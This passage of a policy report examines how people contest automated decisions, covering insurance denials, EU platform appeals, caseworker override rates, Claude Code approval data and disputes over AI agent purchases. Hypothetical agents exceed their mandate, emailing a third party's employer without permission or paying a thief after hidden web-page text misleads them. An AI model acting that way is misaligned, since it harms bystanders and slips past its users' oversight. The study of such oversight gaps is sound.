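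Medicaid patients can also request a state hearing, where they may have to assemble evidence and present their case to an official who need not have medical training. They requested hearings for only 2% of upheld denials. Of the denials that went to a hearing, 38% were reversed.

Automatic referral begins only after someone files a first appeal, so it does not help with the 88.5% of Medicare Advantage denials that went unchallenged. For those, someone has to check a sample of denials whether or not anyone complained. The inspector general recommended requiring states to do this for Medicaid. Only 13 of the 37 states already did so regularly, and several of them found that plans had wrongly refused care, including drug treatment and health screening for children.

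### Decisions known to be automated

Social media companies make far more decisions than health insurers. The Digital Services Act, an EU law on online platforms, requires them to record their reasons whenever they restrict a user's content and to disclose whether the decision was automated. The European Commission's public database held about 3.8 billion of these decisions from six months of 2026, and 43% of them were fully automated. A removed post usually matters less than a refused housing benefit, although an account suspension can cut off someone's income.

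Under the EU's Digital Services Act, users can complain to the platform, which must then reconsider. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users challenged 165 million decisions in the law's first two years, and platforms reversed 30% of them. If platforms had restricted content at the 2026 pace throughout, users would have appealed about 1% of decisions. This estimate is rough because the pace varied and the totals for appeals and restrictions may not cover the same platforms.

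The Commission's total combines appeals against automated decisions with appeals against human ones, so it doesn't show whether automated decisions are more likely to be wrong. The figures also don't cover requests for human review under Article 22 of the GDPR.

The Digital Services Act requires accuracy data that the American insurance records lack. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026) explains that platforms must report the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation, and that the largest must break the accuracy figures down by official EU language. For content that a system removes automatically, the figures must include precision, the share of removals that were correct. The remainder is the share that were wrong, including those that nobody appealed. A platform could therefore publish the equivalent of the inspector general's 13% without waiting for complaints,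 provided it checks a fair sample and applies a sound standard.

### Disputes outside the platform

Users who disagree with a platform can also go to an independent dispute body, usually for free. The Commission counted over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025, and the platforms lost 52% of the closed cases.

Numbers have risen quickly since then. Appeals Centre Europe, one of these bodies, received more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). It found about 12,400 eligible and decided some 10,300. In 72% of its decisions, it ruled for the user by default because the platform had not sent the content. In the other 28%, it examined the content and disagreed with the platform 59% of the time.

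Users won 88% of cases if default rulings are counted as reversals. The 59% is more informative, because nobody established whether the platform was right in the cases decided by default.

Even that figure combines opposite complaints. Most of the cases the centre examined came from people who wanted a platform to remove someone else's post, and the centre sided with them 63% of the time. Duarte's position is closer to that of users who had lost their own content or accounts. They won 52% of the cases about removed content and 35% of those about suspended accounts, though the 35% comes from fewer than 150 decisions. More than 5,000 eligible requests concerned suspensions, but platforms seldom supplied the material needed to judge them.

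The centre handles posts in most EU languages, but its forms are available in only seven: Dutch, English, French, German, Italian, Polish and Spanish. Someone whose Portuguese post was removed would have to dispute the removal in one of those languages. Decisions take an average of 65 days, and the platform doesn't have to follow them.

Platforms differ widely in how often they comply. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, gives figures from User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin where Eder and Russo work. Users who complained about TikTok got the result they wanted 69% of the time, either because TikTok conceded early or because it followed the ruling. For Meta's platforms the figure was below 7%. A high overturn rate is of little use to people whose accounts stay closed, just as it would be of little use to benefits claimants if reviewers could only recommend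 a payment.

### Half of families, or one denial in nine

Surveys suggest that people appeal denials much more often than insurance records indicate. The Commonwealth Fund's *How Health Insurance Coverage Denials Affect Americans*, published in June 2026, surveyed 4,589 privately insured adults aged 19 to 64. Of these, 21% said that they or a family member had been denied care recommended by a doctor in the previous year. About half of that group said they had appealed. In the insurance records, people appealed 11.5% of denials in Medicare Advantage and 0.3% of denied Marketplace claims.

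Much of the gap probably arises because surveys count people while insurers' records count denials. A family that receives five denials and appeals one of them may count as having appealed in a survey, but it adds one appeal and five denials to an insurer's records. If each denial had an independent 11.5% chance of being appealed, 46% of families with five denials would appeal at least once.

People are also more likely to remember a refused scan than a rejected claim that the doctor's office corrected, which they may never have heard about. And patients may call something an appeal that the insurer doesn't record as one. For example, John, a man in his sixties in one of the Commonwealth Fund's focus groups, planned to appeal a refusal of physical therapy by getting his therapist to resubmit the request with a better argument. In an earlier KFF survey, only one in ten insured adults who had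 a problem with their insurance reported filing a formal appeal, though many of those problems would not have been denials.

The survey also covered a different population, people with private insurance who are mostly younger than Medicare's members. Response rates were low, at 14.4% for people contacted by post and 1.5% for those contacted on prepaid mobiles, and people with a grievance against an insurer may be more willing to respond. These limits don't make the survey wrong, but it measures how many affected families tried to challenge a denial, while the records measure how many denials were formally challenged. An agency checking whether its errors get corrected needs the figure from the records.

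People in the survey also had less success than Medicare Advantage patients. Among those who challenged a prior authorization denial, 30% got the recommended care and about 25% got approval for a different kind of care. A third of those who challenged a denied claim had their bill reduced or cancelled. Some were still waiting for an answer when the interviewers called. Of those who had received an answer about prior authorization, nearly 80% had waited two weeks or more.

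### Why people don't appeal

Many people who had not appealed told the Commonwealth Fund that they thought it would make no difference. Others weren't sure they had the right to appeal, or didn't know whom to contact. The Fund's 2023 survey also found that, of the people who did not challenge a bill they thought their insurance should have covered, over half were unsure they were allowed to (Gupta 2024, *Unforeseen Health Care Bills and Coverage Denials by Health Insurers*).

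The belief that appeals are futile looks mistaken for Medicare Advantage, where four in five appeals succeed, but it is closer to the truth for Marketplace claims, where roughly one in three succeeds. People may also reasonably decide that appealing takes too much effort. Sally, a woman in her forties disputing an ultrasound bill, described being passed from one person to another and waiting days for a call back. Software that drafts appeals could save her some writing, but it can't make the insurer respond faster.

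Financial pressure can lead people to pay a bill rather than challenge a denial. Oscar, in his thirties, was busy and feared that an unpaid bill would hurt his credit record, so he paid for laboratory tests that his insurer had refused to cover. Other patients said that their doctors or hospitals had threatened to send bills to debt collectors while an appeal was pending. Households without savings can less easily risk waiting, so a right to appeal that doesn't suspend the debt is less useful to them.

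Evidence on income, language and disability is limited. KFF found in 2023 that 40% of insured adults believed they could take a denial to a government agency or an independent medical expert. The share was 58% among people with Medicare, 45% with Medicaid and 34% with Marketplace insurance. Medicaid is for people with low incomes, so knowledge of this right doesn't simply rise with income.

The Commonwealth Fund's interviewers worked only in English and Spanish, and its findings on denials exclude people on Medicare and Medicaid, which cover many disabled Americans. The survey would probably miss someone like Duarte because nobody had addressed her in a language she reads well, and she might never appeal for the same reason.

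Denial letters cause some of the confusion about rights. State officials told the inspector general that they had found Medicaid notices that were hard to understand, gave no reason for the denial, or failed to explain how to appeal. One state found that its plans had left out the deadline for requesting a hearing. An agency could fix these faults much faster than it could persuade people that an appeal is worth the trouble.

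## Records of how often people override automated outputs

Teresa Duarte would not need to appeal if an official noticed the outdated wage figure and stopped the refusal. An organisation can count such interventions by comparing what its system recommended with what its staff decided. The share of outputs that staff change is the override rate. Records of officials overriding outputs come from scoring tools, mostly in job centres, while records of people overriding AI agents come almost entirely from computer programming.

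### Two offices with the same override rate

Suppose two benefits offices use the same agent. In each office, the agent decides 1,000 cases and gets 10 wrong, and staff override 10 of its decisions.

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions by the agent | 10 | 10 |
| Overrides | 10 | 10 |
| Overrides that corrected a wrong decision | 10 | 0 |
| Overrides that spoiled a correct decision | 0 | 10 |
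| Wrong decisions after review | 0 | 20 |

Both offices report an override rate of 1%, but Office A's staff caught every error and Office B's staff doubled the number. If $e$ is again the system's error rate, and $h$ and $a$ the shares of wrong and correct outputs that people change, the override rate is

$$o = e\,h + (1-e)\,a$$

and many combinations of $e$, $h$ and $a$ give the same $o$.

The override rate limits the share of errors that people can have corrected, because $h$ can't exceed $o/e$. If 10% of outputs are wrong and staff change 1%, at least nine in ten errors go uncorrected. A very low override rate is a bad sign if there is separate evidence that the system is often wrong. Without that evidence, it could just as well mean that the system rarely makes mistakes.

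To tell the two offices apart, an auditor would need the agent's original output, the final decision and the evidence on file. An official who has seen neither the output nor the decision would then decide again a random sample of the overridden cases and another of the unchanged cases. The second sample has to be large, because Office B's 10 missed errors are among 990 unchanged cases, and a sample of 100 would miss all of them about a third of the time. Logs of which records the staff opened, and for how long, would also help, though they can only show whether a proper review was possible.

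### Polish job centres

According to GISWatch, Polish job centres used a scoring tool between 2014 and 2019 to sort unemployed people into three profiles. The tool used 24 items of information, eight from the person's file and the rest from an interview. About a third of people fell into the third profile, which excluded them from most training and job programmes. The tool proposed a profile, and the counsellor could change it.

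Counsellors changed 0.58% of profiles, according to ministry figures cited in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska. At that rate, a counsellor with 234 unemployed people, the 2014 average, would change one or two profiles. Almost half of the counsellors (49.3%) had changed a profile at least once.

Counsellors could accept the computer's profile without explanation, but to change it they had to type a justification, and they saw a green warning that the system recorded every change. They also had little time to form a different view, since 69% of interviews in 2015 lasted four minutes or less. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* adds that staff feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a change.

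In an official evaluation, 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work, so the low override rate doesn't mean that the staff trusted the tool. These counsellors had practical reasons to accept a result they doubted, whereas laboratory studies usually attribute uncritical acceptance to automation bias. *How Context Matters*, a later study of the same system, groups such practical reasons under policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. It argues that earlier research had concentrated on the cognitive limits of the people doing the checking.

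There is also good reason to think the tool was often wrong. *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?* ("Are the algorithms misleading?"; Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska, 2021) found that it failed basic standards for data quality and for choosing and using a statistical model. Poland's audit office considered the tool ineffective and potentially discriminatory. If at least one profile in ten was wrong, the counsellors' changes corrected at most about 6% of the errors.

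However, counsellors could also influence a profile before the computer calculated it. They had to fit each answer about obstacles to work into one of 22 options, which did not include homelessness or a criminal record. If a homeless person's only problem seemed to be the lack of an address, one counsellor entered "too much competition". Some counsellors made sure that homeless people ended up in the third profile whatever the score. The applicant could not see which answers the counsellor ticked and could not appeal against the profile.

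The override rate doesn't measure this kind of discretion, which an agent can exercise instead of a person. When Duarte's agent records her sister's help as income, it makes the same kind of choice as the counsellor who ticked "too much competition". An official who sees only the finished form has no reason to object to the refusal.

Overrides could also go against the applicant. The ministry's training materials told counsellors that they could change a profile when a person's attitude did not seem to match their answers. An agency that reports overrides should therefore count those that helped applicants separately from those that hurt them.

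In 2018 Poland's Constitutional Court ruled that an act of parliament should have specified what data the system could use, and the government decided to scrap it by December 2019. The reasons for ending it were unrelated to the override figures.

### More overrides and worse results in Sweden

Swedish caseworkers went against their algorithm far more often, in about 13% of cases, but this seems to have led to worse results. *Prediction versus Discretion* (Rambjer, 2025) examined 130,705 decisions from 2022 about whether jobseekers should join a support programme or search for work by themselves. The algorithm estimated each person's chance of finding work and recommended programmes for those with the poorest prospects.

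Jobseekers booked a time slot without knowing which caseworker they would get, so the assignment was close to random. Rambjer could therefore compare similar people whose caseworkers departed from the recommendation at different rates. Jobseekers whose caseworkers departed from it more often were less likely to find full-time work within six months.

The caseworkers were also worse than the algorithm at choosing who could look for work without help. Among the people they left to search by themselves, the employment rate was 1.3 percentage points lower than Rambjer estimates it would have been with the algorithm's choices. Only a fifth of caseworkers beat the algorithm on this measure. The algorithm classified 68% of outcomes correctly, compared with an expected 57% for random classification, so it was not hard to beat. The employment service updated the algorithm in April 2023 because of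 its poor performance.

These results don't prove that the caseworkers judged people badly, because they were supposed to consider what the jobseeker wanted, and Rambjer thinks that many were pursuing aims other than the algorithm's. When caseworkers gave good job prospects as their reason for rejecting a programme, their choices were better than chance. They also shifted programme places towards people born in Sweden, because the algorithm had recommended immigrants more often than their job prospects justified. Employment then fell among the Swedish-born and did not change among immigrants.

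The 13% can't be compared directly with Poland's 0.58%. The Polish software recorded each change of profile, while Rambjer had to infer many of the Swedish decisions from whether the person started a programme within three months.

### A faulty score in Allegheny County

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provides stronger evidence that officials can catch a machine's errors. Its call workers decide whether a report of possible child neglect or abuse needs an investigation, and a tool scores the children's risk to help them. For a time, a technical fault made the tool miscalculate some scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga et al., 2020) examines how the workers responded to the wrong scores.

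The workers overrode the recommendation more often when the score was wrong, and in many of these cases they were right to. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* explains that the fault affected inputs about a family's past contact with child welfare services, and that the workers could look up the correct information in the county's data systems. They also used their experience and outside information to send some low-scoring cases for investigation.

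Because of the fault, the researchers knew that certain scores were wrong, whereas the Polish figures don't identify wrong outputs. They could therefore examine whether people overrode the wrong scores, as well as how often they overrode scores overall. The errors were often mild, so the study provides less evidence about how people respond to badly wrong scores. A wrong score also doesn't settle whether a family needed an investigation, because the score is only one part of the decision.

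Access to the underlying records may explain much of the workers' success. An official who can open Duarte's payroll record and see its date could catch the agent's mistake, but one who sees only "income above the limit" would have to guess. The Swedish caseworkers were closer to the second official's position because they saw the recommendation but not the score behind it.

### A doctor's signature in 1.2 seconds

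The time people spend on each case is sometimes more informative than the number of decisions they change. In March 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at the US insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 payment requests over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Software flagged claims where the diagnosis did not match the company's list of accepted tests and procedures, and a doctor then signed the denials.

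Cigna replied that the software was a simple sorting tool, not AI, and that it helped pay doctors faster. Patients in California sued the company that July. The 1.2-second average doesn't prove that any particular denial was wrong, since a fixed rule can correctly detect a mismatch between two codes. But nobody can read a medical file in that time, so the doctor's signature added hardly any protection when the rule was wrong.

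### Employers who thought they were making the decisions

Many employers do not realise how little their staff contribute to automated decisions. The UK regulator, the ICO, gathered evidence from more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 for *Recruitment rewired*, and concluded that many were probably relying on solely automated decisions. The employers took part voluntarily, and the exercise was not an audit. If more careful employers were more willing to take part, practice elsewhere may be worse.

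Most of them called the software decision support. It scored candidates on written answers, games or interviews, and a hiring manager chose from a dashboard who went through to the next stage. But the ICO often saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates. In one of its case studies, the tool marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review everyone but concentrates on the greens, looks at some of the ambers and only glances at the reds before rejecting them.

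The same hiring round can therefore involve real human judgement for the successful candidates and none for the rejected ones. The regulator treats the rejection of the reds as solely automated, even though a manager clicked the button. An override rate for the whole round would hide this difference. The ICO's *Key findings* give the example of a company with 10,000 applications for 100 roles. If its managers studied the top 500 candidates and changed the software's recommendation for 50 of them, they would have overridden 10% of the recommendations they reviewed, but nobody would have checked the other 9,500 candidates, where any wrongly rejected people are most likely to be.

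The employers had not put the required safeguards in place because they didn't think they were making automated decisions. Many did have an ordinary procedure for contesting a hiring decision, which the ICO calls a good basis to build on. Its *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026) reports that the regulator also wrote to 16 organisations that were probably making automated decisions, and that they have committed to acting on its recommendations. The ICO examined procedures, not outcomes, so its findings contain no error rate.

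### Why 84% of firms can say that they check

Surveys are more reassuring. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence Adoption Research* (2026) is based on telephone interviews with 700 businesses that use AI, conducted between February and May 2025. Of these, 84% reported either "some" or "significant" checking of AI output, and only 2% reported none.

The survey and the regulator's findings can both be right because they concern different things. Of the firms using AI, 85% used it to process or generate text and only 7% used agents. One interviewee described a colleague proofreading a blog post written by ChatGPT. The colleague knows the subject and can see the whole output, so this is a real check, but it is weak evidence of how a manager treats a job application after seeing thousands of others.

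The survey also counted firms rather than decisions, so an employer whose managers read the green applications but click through the red ones without reading them could truthfully report "some" checking, and perhaps "significant" checking. In follow-up interviews, most businesses said they always reviewed AI output, but only a few had a set procedure for this. The person who had used the AI was usually responsible for checking its output.

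The ICO cites a survey with a narrower question that produced a much higher figure. Zinc, a company that sells background checks, surveyed 1,000 UK recruitment and personnel professionals, and 37% said they automated rejections entirely. The two surveys had different respondents, so the gap between 37% and 2% is only suggestive, but it is consistent with the ICO's finding that human involvement is weakest for the people an employer turns down.

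### Programmers and their agents

The largest published record of people supervising AI agents comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software. In its original default mode, it asked users for permission before running a command or changing a file. Users approved 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave the figure as 93%.

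Rejections therefore fell from 7% to 3%, which is hard to interpret for the reason illustrated in the two-office table. The agent may have proposed fewer bad commands, or users may have paid less attention. Anthropic accepts that most of the requests were probably for safe, routine commands, but suspects that many people click without reading.

Anthropic has some direct evidence for this suspicion. It hired testers through a research company, which replaced one request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. Most testers approved it, and they did worse the longer they worked. An automatic check that uses another AI model to judge each command stopped far more of them. The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than real users, and Anthropic has an interest in the result because the check is part of its product. The company still recommends that people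 review high-stakes changes themselves.

This test measures $h$, the share of bad outputs that people catch, which the 97% figure cannot measure. It doesn't measure how often people reject a good command. It also used obviously dangerous commands, whereas an error like the one in Duarte's case is a real wage figure that is several months old.

Users object much more often when the agent presents a plan for the work, rejecting 39% of plans. Some may reject a sound plan because they prefer another approach, so this figure doesn't measure how many plans were wrong. Still, it suggests that people engage more with a single plan than with dozens of small requests. An agency might get a better review by showing an official the agent's proposed decision, the wage records it relied on and the period they cover than by asking for approval each time the agent opens a file.

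### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), experienced users gave the agent more freedom but also interrupted it more often. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users interrupted the agent in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

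Anthropic interprets this as people watching for trouble instead of approving each step. That is plausible, but someone who has approved everything in advance can stop a mistake only by interrupting, so interruptions would increase somewhat even if experienced users were no more watchful. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have been different from other users to begin with.

Not every interruption is an override. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). In 17% of cases the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone. Claude itself sorted the interruptions into these categories.

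People also seem to supervise agents less on more complex tasks. Anthropic examined individual actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. A human was involved in some way in 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% of those on the most complex. If benefits agents followed the same pattern, a case like Duarte's, with irregular hours and help from a relative, would get less human attention than a simple one.

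Anthropic began making the automatic check the default for individual and team subscribers in August 2026, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. The agent now asks the user for approval mainly when the check has blocked something, so future approval rates will cover fewer and more doubtful requests than the 97% figure did.

All these figures concern coding, not benefits or credit. A programmer has asked for the work, suffers much of the harm from a mistake and often finds out within minutes whether the program runs. A benefits official who approves a wrong refusal may never learn of it, because the applicant may give up.

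## Early evidence on disputes over what agents do, and on appeals written with AI

A programmer can usually restore a file that an agent has damaged, but undoing an agent's mistaken payment or message depends on a shop, a bank or the recipient. Consumer agents that buy, book and send messages are recent, and the evidence on disputes over them consists mainly of payment rules, lawyers' analyses and accounts by companies that sell dispute services. It includes very few real disputes.

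### A phone that doesn't work

Suppose Teresa Duarte's phone breaks while she is waiting to hear from the agency. She gives her own agent a payment card and tells it to buy a used phone for under $150 that will arrive by Friday. The agent pays $140 for one that arrives on Thursday. The phone is locked to another network, so her prepaid SIM card won't work in it, and the shop doesn't take returns on used phones.

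The agent kept to the price, product and date Duarte authorised, but it broke a condition she hadn't thought to state, that the phone should work. *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a note by the US law firm Goodwin, gives a similar example, in which a connecting flight meets every instruction but leaves the passenger one hour to clear customs and re-check her bags.

Duarte will next look at the agent's log, which will probably show the shop, the price and the time of payment, all in order. The AI vendor TinyFish points out that such records show what the agent processed but not how it interpreted the request or why it preferred one option. Duarte needs to know whether the listing mentioned the lock. If it did, the agent overlooked it. If it didn't, the shop misdescribed the phone, and she has a much better claim.

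The shop's records of an agent's order are also poor. Chargeflow's *AI Agent Chargeback Liability* (2026), a guide by a company that fights payment disputes for shops, explains that shops normally defend a sale with the customer's browsing history, device and internet address. When an agent places the order, these are missing or belong to the AI company.

The shop can refund her voluntarily, or her card issuer can take the money back from the shop (a chargeback). The company behind the agent usually takes part in neither process, because under the main protocols for agent purchases the shop remains the seller and handles refunds. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet for some of its US subscribers in November 2026. Under the wallet's terms, according to Chargeflow, OpenAI neither decides nor pays for refunds unless the law requires it. The wallet is instead meant to prevent disputes by having the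 user approve each purchase with a check such as Face ID, and approve it again if the shop, item, amount or delivery changes. This would have helped Duarte only if the approval screen had mentioned the lock.

### Whether the purchase was unauthorised

Payment law protects people well against unauthorised payments, so much depends on whether the phone counts as one.

| How Duarte paid | Is the purchase unauthorised? | What she can still try |
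|---|---|---|
| US debit card | Probably not, because she gave the agent her card details | The shop, or any extra rights from the card network |
| US credit card | Probably not, because the agent had at least apparent authority | A dispute over goods she did not accept or that were not delivered as agreed |
| Stablecoin (a digital token tied to a currency) | The usual protections for unauthorised payments do not apply | The shop, or her contract with the wallet company |
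| UK or EU payment account | Unclear | A complaint to the payment company |

Under the US rules for debit cards, a person who gives someone else their card details is generally liable for what the recipient does with them, even if the recipient exceeds instructions. Goodwin calls this largely settled between customer and bank, unless the customer has told the bank that she withdrew permission. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026) more cautiously concludes that consumers "may be liable" for their agents' mistakes. The law firm FBT Gibbons agrees that a mistaken purchase by an agent probably counts as authorised, but notes that the federal consumer finance regulator has not addressed the question. These readings seem right on the wording of the rules, though a regulator could still decide that giving card details to software differs from giving them to a friend.

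The credit card rules give Duarte more scope to dispute the purchase, but she may struggle to show that the shop broke the agreement because the phone matches its listing. If she wins, the shop normally bears the loss. Goodwin warns merchants that buyers who simply dislike an agent's choice have a reason to describe it as a failure of delivery. Large shops can shift this risk to the agent's provider by contract, but small ones rarely have the bargaining power.

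Duarte could also complain to the company that runs the agent. No statute settles that dispute, so the result would depend on what she said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist.

### Card-network rules

According to *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026), Visa released a new framework for agent payments on 18 April 2026. According to Chargeflow, the 24 October edition requires a registered agent provider to check the cardholder's identity, obtain her consent, buy only within her criteria and keep an order confirmation available for at least 120 days. It also makes the cardholder responsible for whatever the provider does, as if she had made the payment herself.

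If an agent told to spend $150 spends $300, the provider has broken Visa's rules, but the cardholder is still responsible for the payment. Visa can expel the provider from its programme, though that wouldn't return the cardholder's money. The rules contain no dispute procedure for agent purchases, and Visa has not explained how a bank should weigh the provider's duty against the cardholder's in a particular case.

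Mastercard's public processing rules don't mention agents, according to FBT Gibbons. Mastercard issues tokens that tie an agent to one user and acknowledges that the industry still has to establish protocols and rules.

In April 2026, American Express made a more generous promise to protect eligible customers from charges caused by an agent's error, provided that the agent is registered and has sent the company an authenticated record of what the customer wanted. The company said this protection would come "in the future" and did not explain in the announcement what counts as an error. It is therefore unclear whether the promise would cover Duarte's locked phone, since the agent in that case followed the record exactly.

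The choice of payment method can matter more than any of these rules. FBT Gibbons describes x402, a protocol that lets an agent pay in stablecoins without human involvement. Payments settle at once, with no right to a chargeback. An agent told to find the lowest price might choose x402 to save on card fees, and Duarte would lose her card rights without having decided to give them up.

### Europe's unsettled answer

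UK law treats a payment as unauthorised if the payer did not consent in the form agreed with the payment company. It doesn't settle whether consent to "a phone under $150" covers the particular phone an agent buys. Malcolm Dowden, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, thinks the core issue is deciding when an agent's payment exceeds the authority the payer gave it. Ashurst, another law firm, finds it unclear who is liable when an agent misreads its instructions.

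The UK Treasury has consulted on whether the rules on consent, authentication and liability still suit such payments (Lewis Silkin, 2026). The consultation closed on 6 October, and the government had published no response by mid-November, according to Chargeflow.

Taylor Wessing (2026) explains that a company without a payment licence can hardly offer a complete payment agent in the EU unless it works with a licensed company. A customer should therefore have a regulated company to complain to. Visa says its European programme links every agent purchase to a verified user and an explicit instruction. This link would help a bank prove that Duarte gave an instruction, but not that the phone was what she meant.

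The EU's new Payment Services Regulation will require payment companies to offer spending limits. It will also treat a payment as unauthorised if a fraudster starts or changes it, according to the European Parliament's *Payment services deal*. This might cover a payment Duarte's agent makes to a thief because of hidden text on a web page, but it would not cover one the agent makes because of its own misreading. Sartor and Orban (2026), in *Payment Services Regulation (PSR) in 2026*, expect companies to have to comply from the first half of 2028.

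### How many disputes there have been

Nobody seems to have published a count of disputed purchases by AI agents, and there may have been few at first. In April 2026 an American Express executive told Fortune (2026) that there had probably been as many press releases about agent purchases as transactions. Only the month before, according to The Paypers, Mastercard and Santander had completed what they called Europe's first live agent payment within a regulated bank.

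Card networks file disputes under codes for the customer's complaint, such as fraud or goods not as described. The codes don't show whether an agent placed the order, so the usual records would not reveal how many disputes involve agent orders. Shops would have to label those orders themselves, as Chargeflow recommends.

Shops have a reason to want these figures, because networks penalise merchants with too many disputes and make no exception for orders placed by agents. In a hypothetical example from Chargeflow, agents place 10% of a shop's orders, and customers dispute 6% of those, compared with 0.6% of other orders. The shop's overall dispute rate nearly doubles, to 1.14%. Such a shop might turn agents away, including those that blind customers use as an alternative input method.

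### Sixty-three documents about agents

Purchases have a dispute system designed for human buyers, but many other agent actions have nothing comparable, judging by *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026). The paper examines 63 public documents from 2020 onwards, including 46 research papers and 17 other sources such as technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. Shi and DiFranzo chose documents with enough detail about how an agent acts, so the sample is not random.

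One researcher coded each function as present, partial, unclear, absent or not applicable. "Present" required explicit evidence and enough detail to recognise what the function did. Recovery required a documented way to undo, pause, compensate for or repair an effect outside the system, and retrying the same task didn't count. Contestability required a way for a person to challenge an action and obtain a review or remedy, so a feedback form with no documented review was not enough.

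| Function | Present | Partial | Unclear or absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools the agent can use | 40 | 15 | 8 |
| Record of what it did | 37 | 23 | 3 |
| Check before a serious action | 6 | 40 | 16 |
| Independent checker | 4 | 36 | 22 |
| Recovery or rollback | 2 | 38 | 22 |
| Contestability | 1 | 28 | 34 |

None of the agent systems in the sample had a clearly documented way for someone to challenge an action. The only document that clearly covered contestability was the general design framework by Alfrink and colleagues, which doesn't describe an agent.

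The counts cover only what documents describe, which may differ from what companies do. A paper on how well an agent navigates websites is unlikely to explain refunds, and a company may keep its complaints procedure in its terms of service. The 17 non-research sources showed the same pattern, with no clear case of recovery, but that is a small group. The large "partial" column also depends heavily on one coder's judgement, and no second coder checked the results. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) reviewed 89 sources in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* and similarly found few documented deployments in which people can reliably trace an agent's actions, keep them within what they delegated and contest them afterwards.

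### People who never used the agent

Suppose Duarte's agent, while collecting evidence for her housing claim, emails her sister's employer to ask how much the sister earns. The sister never gave the agent any permission. She has no account with its provider and can't see its log. Even if her employer tells her about the email, she may not learn that an agent wrote it.

Shi and DiFranzo argue that people in her position have the least protection. Of their 63 documents, 30 clearly acknowledged effects on third parties, but few of these gave the affected people notice or a way to object. Their examples include an agent that cancels another passenger's booking and one that edits a colleague's record. Even if the user consented to such an action, it may not be acceptable to the other person.

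The point is much weaker for money than for messages, bookings and shared records, where the person harmed has no bank to turn to. If somebody else's agent charged the sister's card, she could dispute the payment as unauthorised, and her claim would be stronger than Duarte's claim over the phone because she had authorised nobody.

### Records, delays, contacts and a stop

Much of this could be fixed in the systems that run agents. An action record would connect the email to Duarte's request, the permission the agent relied on, the rule it applied and the data it used. The system has to record the reason when the agent acts, because an explanation the agent writes after a complaint may only be a plausible defence. Shi and DiFranzo propose giving each action an identifier and showing different people different parts of the record. Keeping everything for everyone would create a surveillance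 problem, so the sister would see the email, the authority claimed for it and the organisation responsible, but not Duarte's finances.

A delay gives people time to notice a mistake before it takes effect. If $p$ is the chance that an action is wrong, $n$ the chance that someone notices during the delay and $L$ the loss this would prevent, a delay that costs $D$ is worthwhile when

$$p\,n\,L > D$$

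With a 2% chance of error, a 50% chance of noticing it and a $140 phone, the delay is worth $1.40. An hour's wait probably costs Duarte less than that, but a week without a phone costs more. If the email could cost her sister $5,000 in lost work, holding it is worth $50. With a reversal window, the action takes effect at once, but somebody can undo it later. This suits bookings better than emails. Shi and DiFranzo recommend stronger checks where repair is impossible and few checks on harmless steps, since people stop reading approval requests when they get too many.

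The sister also needs a contact that doesn't require an account with the agent's provider. A link in the email could take her to the record of that email and to someone who can order a correction. With only a general support address, she would have to describe an event she knows almost nothing about. The record has to last until she finds out. Visa's 120-day requirement covers only order confirmations, and only registered providers have to keep them available.

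Finally, people need to be able to stop an agent while it is running. Surapani and colleagues propose checking permission each time the agent calls a tool, instead of granting broad access at the start. If Duarte withdraws permission after the agent has drafted the email, the next check should stop the agent from sending it. Stopping halfway can still cause harm, for instance when an agent has cancelled an old booking but not yet made the new one, so a well-designed agent would secure the new booking first.

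### Appeals written with AI

People also use AI to challenge decisions. *AI Denials & AI Appeals* (Unell, 2026) lists American tools for patients, drawing on an article by Semuels in TIME. Fight Health Insurance drafts appeal letters for free, and Claimable charges about $40 per appeal. Two others check medical bills for errors, for $79 and $129. A drafting tool can reuse arguments that have already worked. For example, if a California regulator has overturned an insurer's demand for an X-ray before an MRI scan, the tool can include the regulator's reasoning in the next patient's letter.

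GetMyYes' *Health Insurance Appeal Help, Step by Step* describes a service that starts with the denial letter. The patient photographs the letter and gets a free summary in plain English, with the deadline and the documents that might help. An appeal packet costs $5 or $20, and the patient sends it herself. The summary may be the most useful part, because many people in the Commonwealth Fund's survey did not know they could appeal or whom to contact.

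Neither Unell nor GetMyYes gives a success rate for AI-drafted appeals. The success rates that Unell quotes, from about 35% to over 80% depending on the type of insurance, cover all appeals. If AI-drafted appeals succeeded as often, a $40 appeal would cost about $50 per success at an 80% rate and $114 at a 35% rate. But customers who pay for help may have larger claims or better evidence than other patients, so even a company's own success rate wouldn't show how much its letters help. A trial could measure this by offering the tool to a random half of patients with a recent denial and comparing how many in each half eventually get their care.

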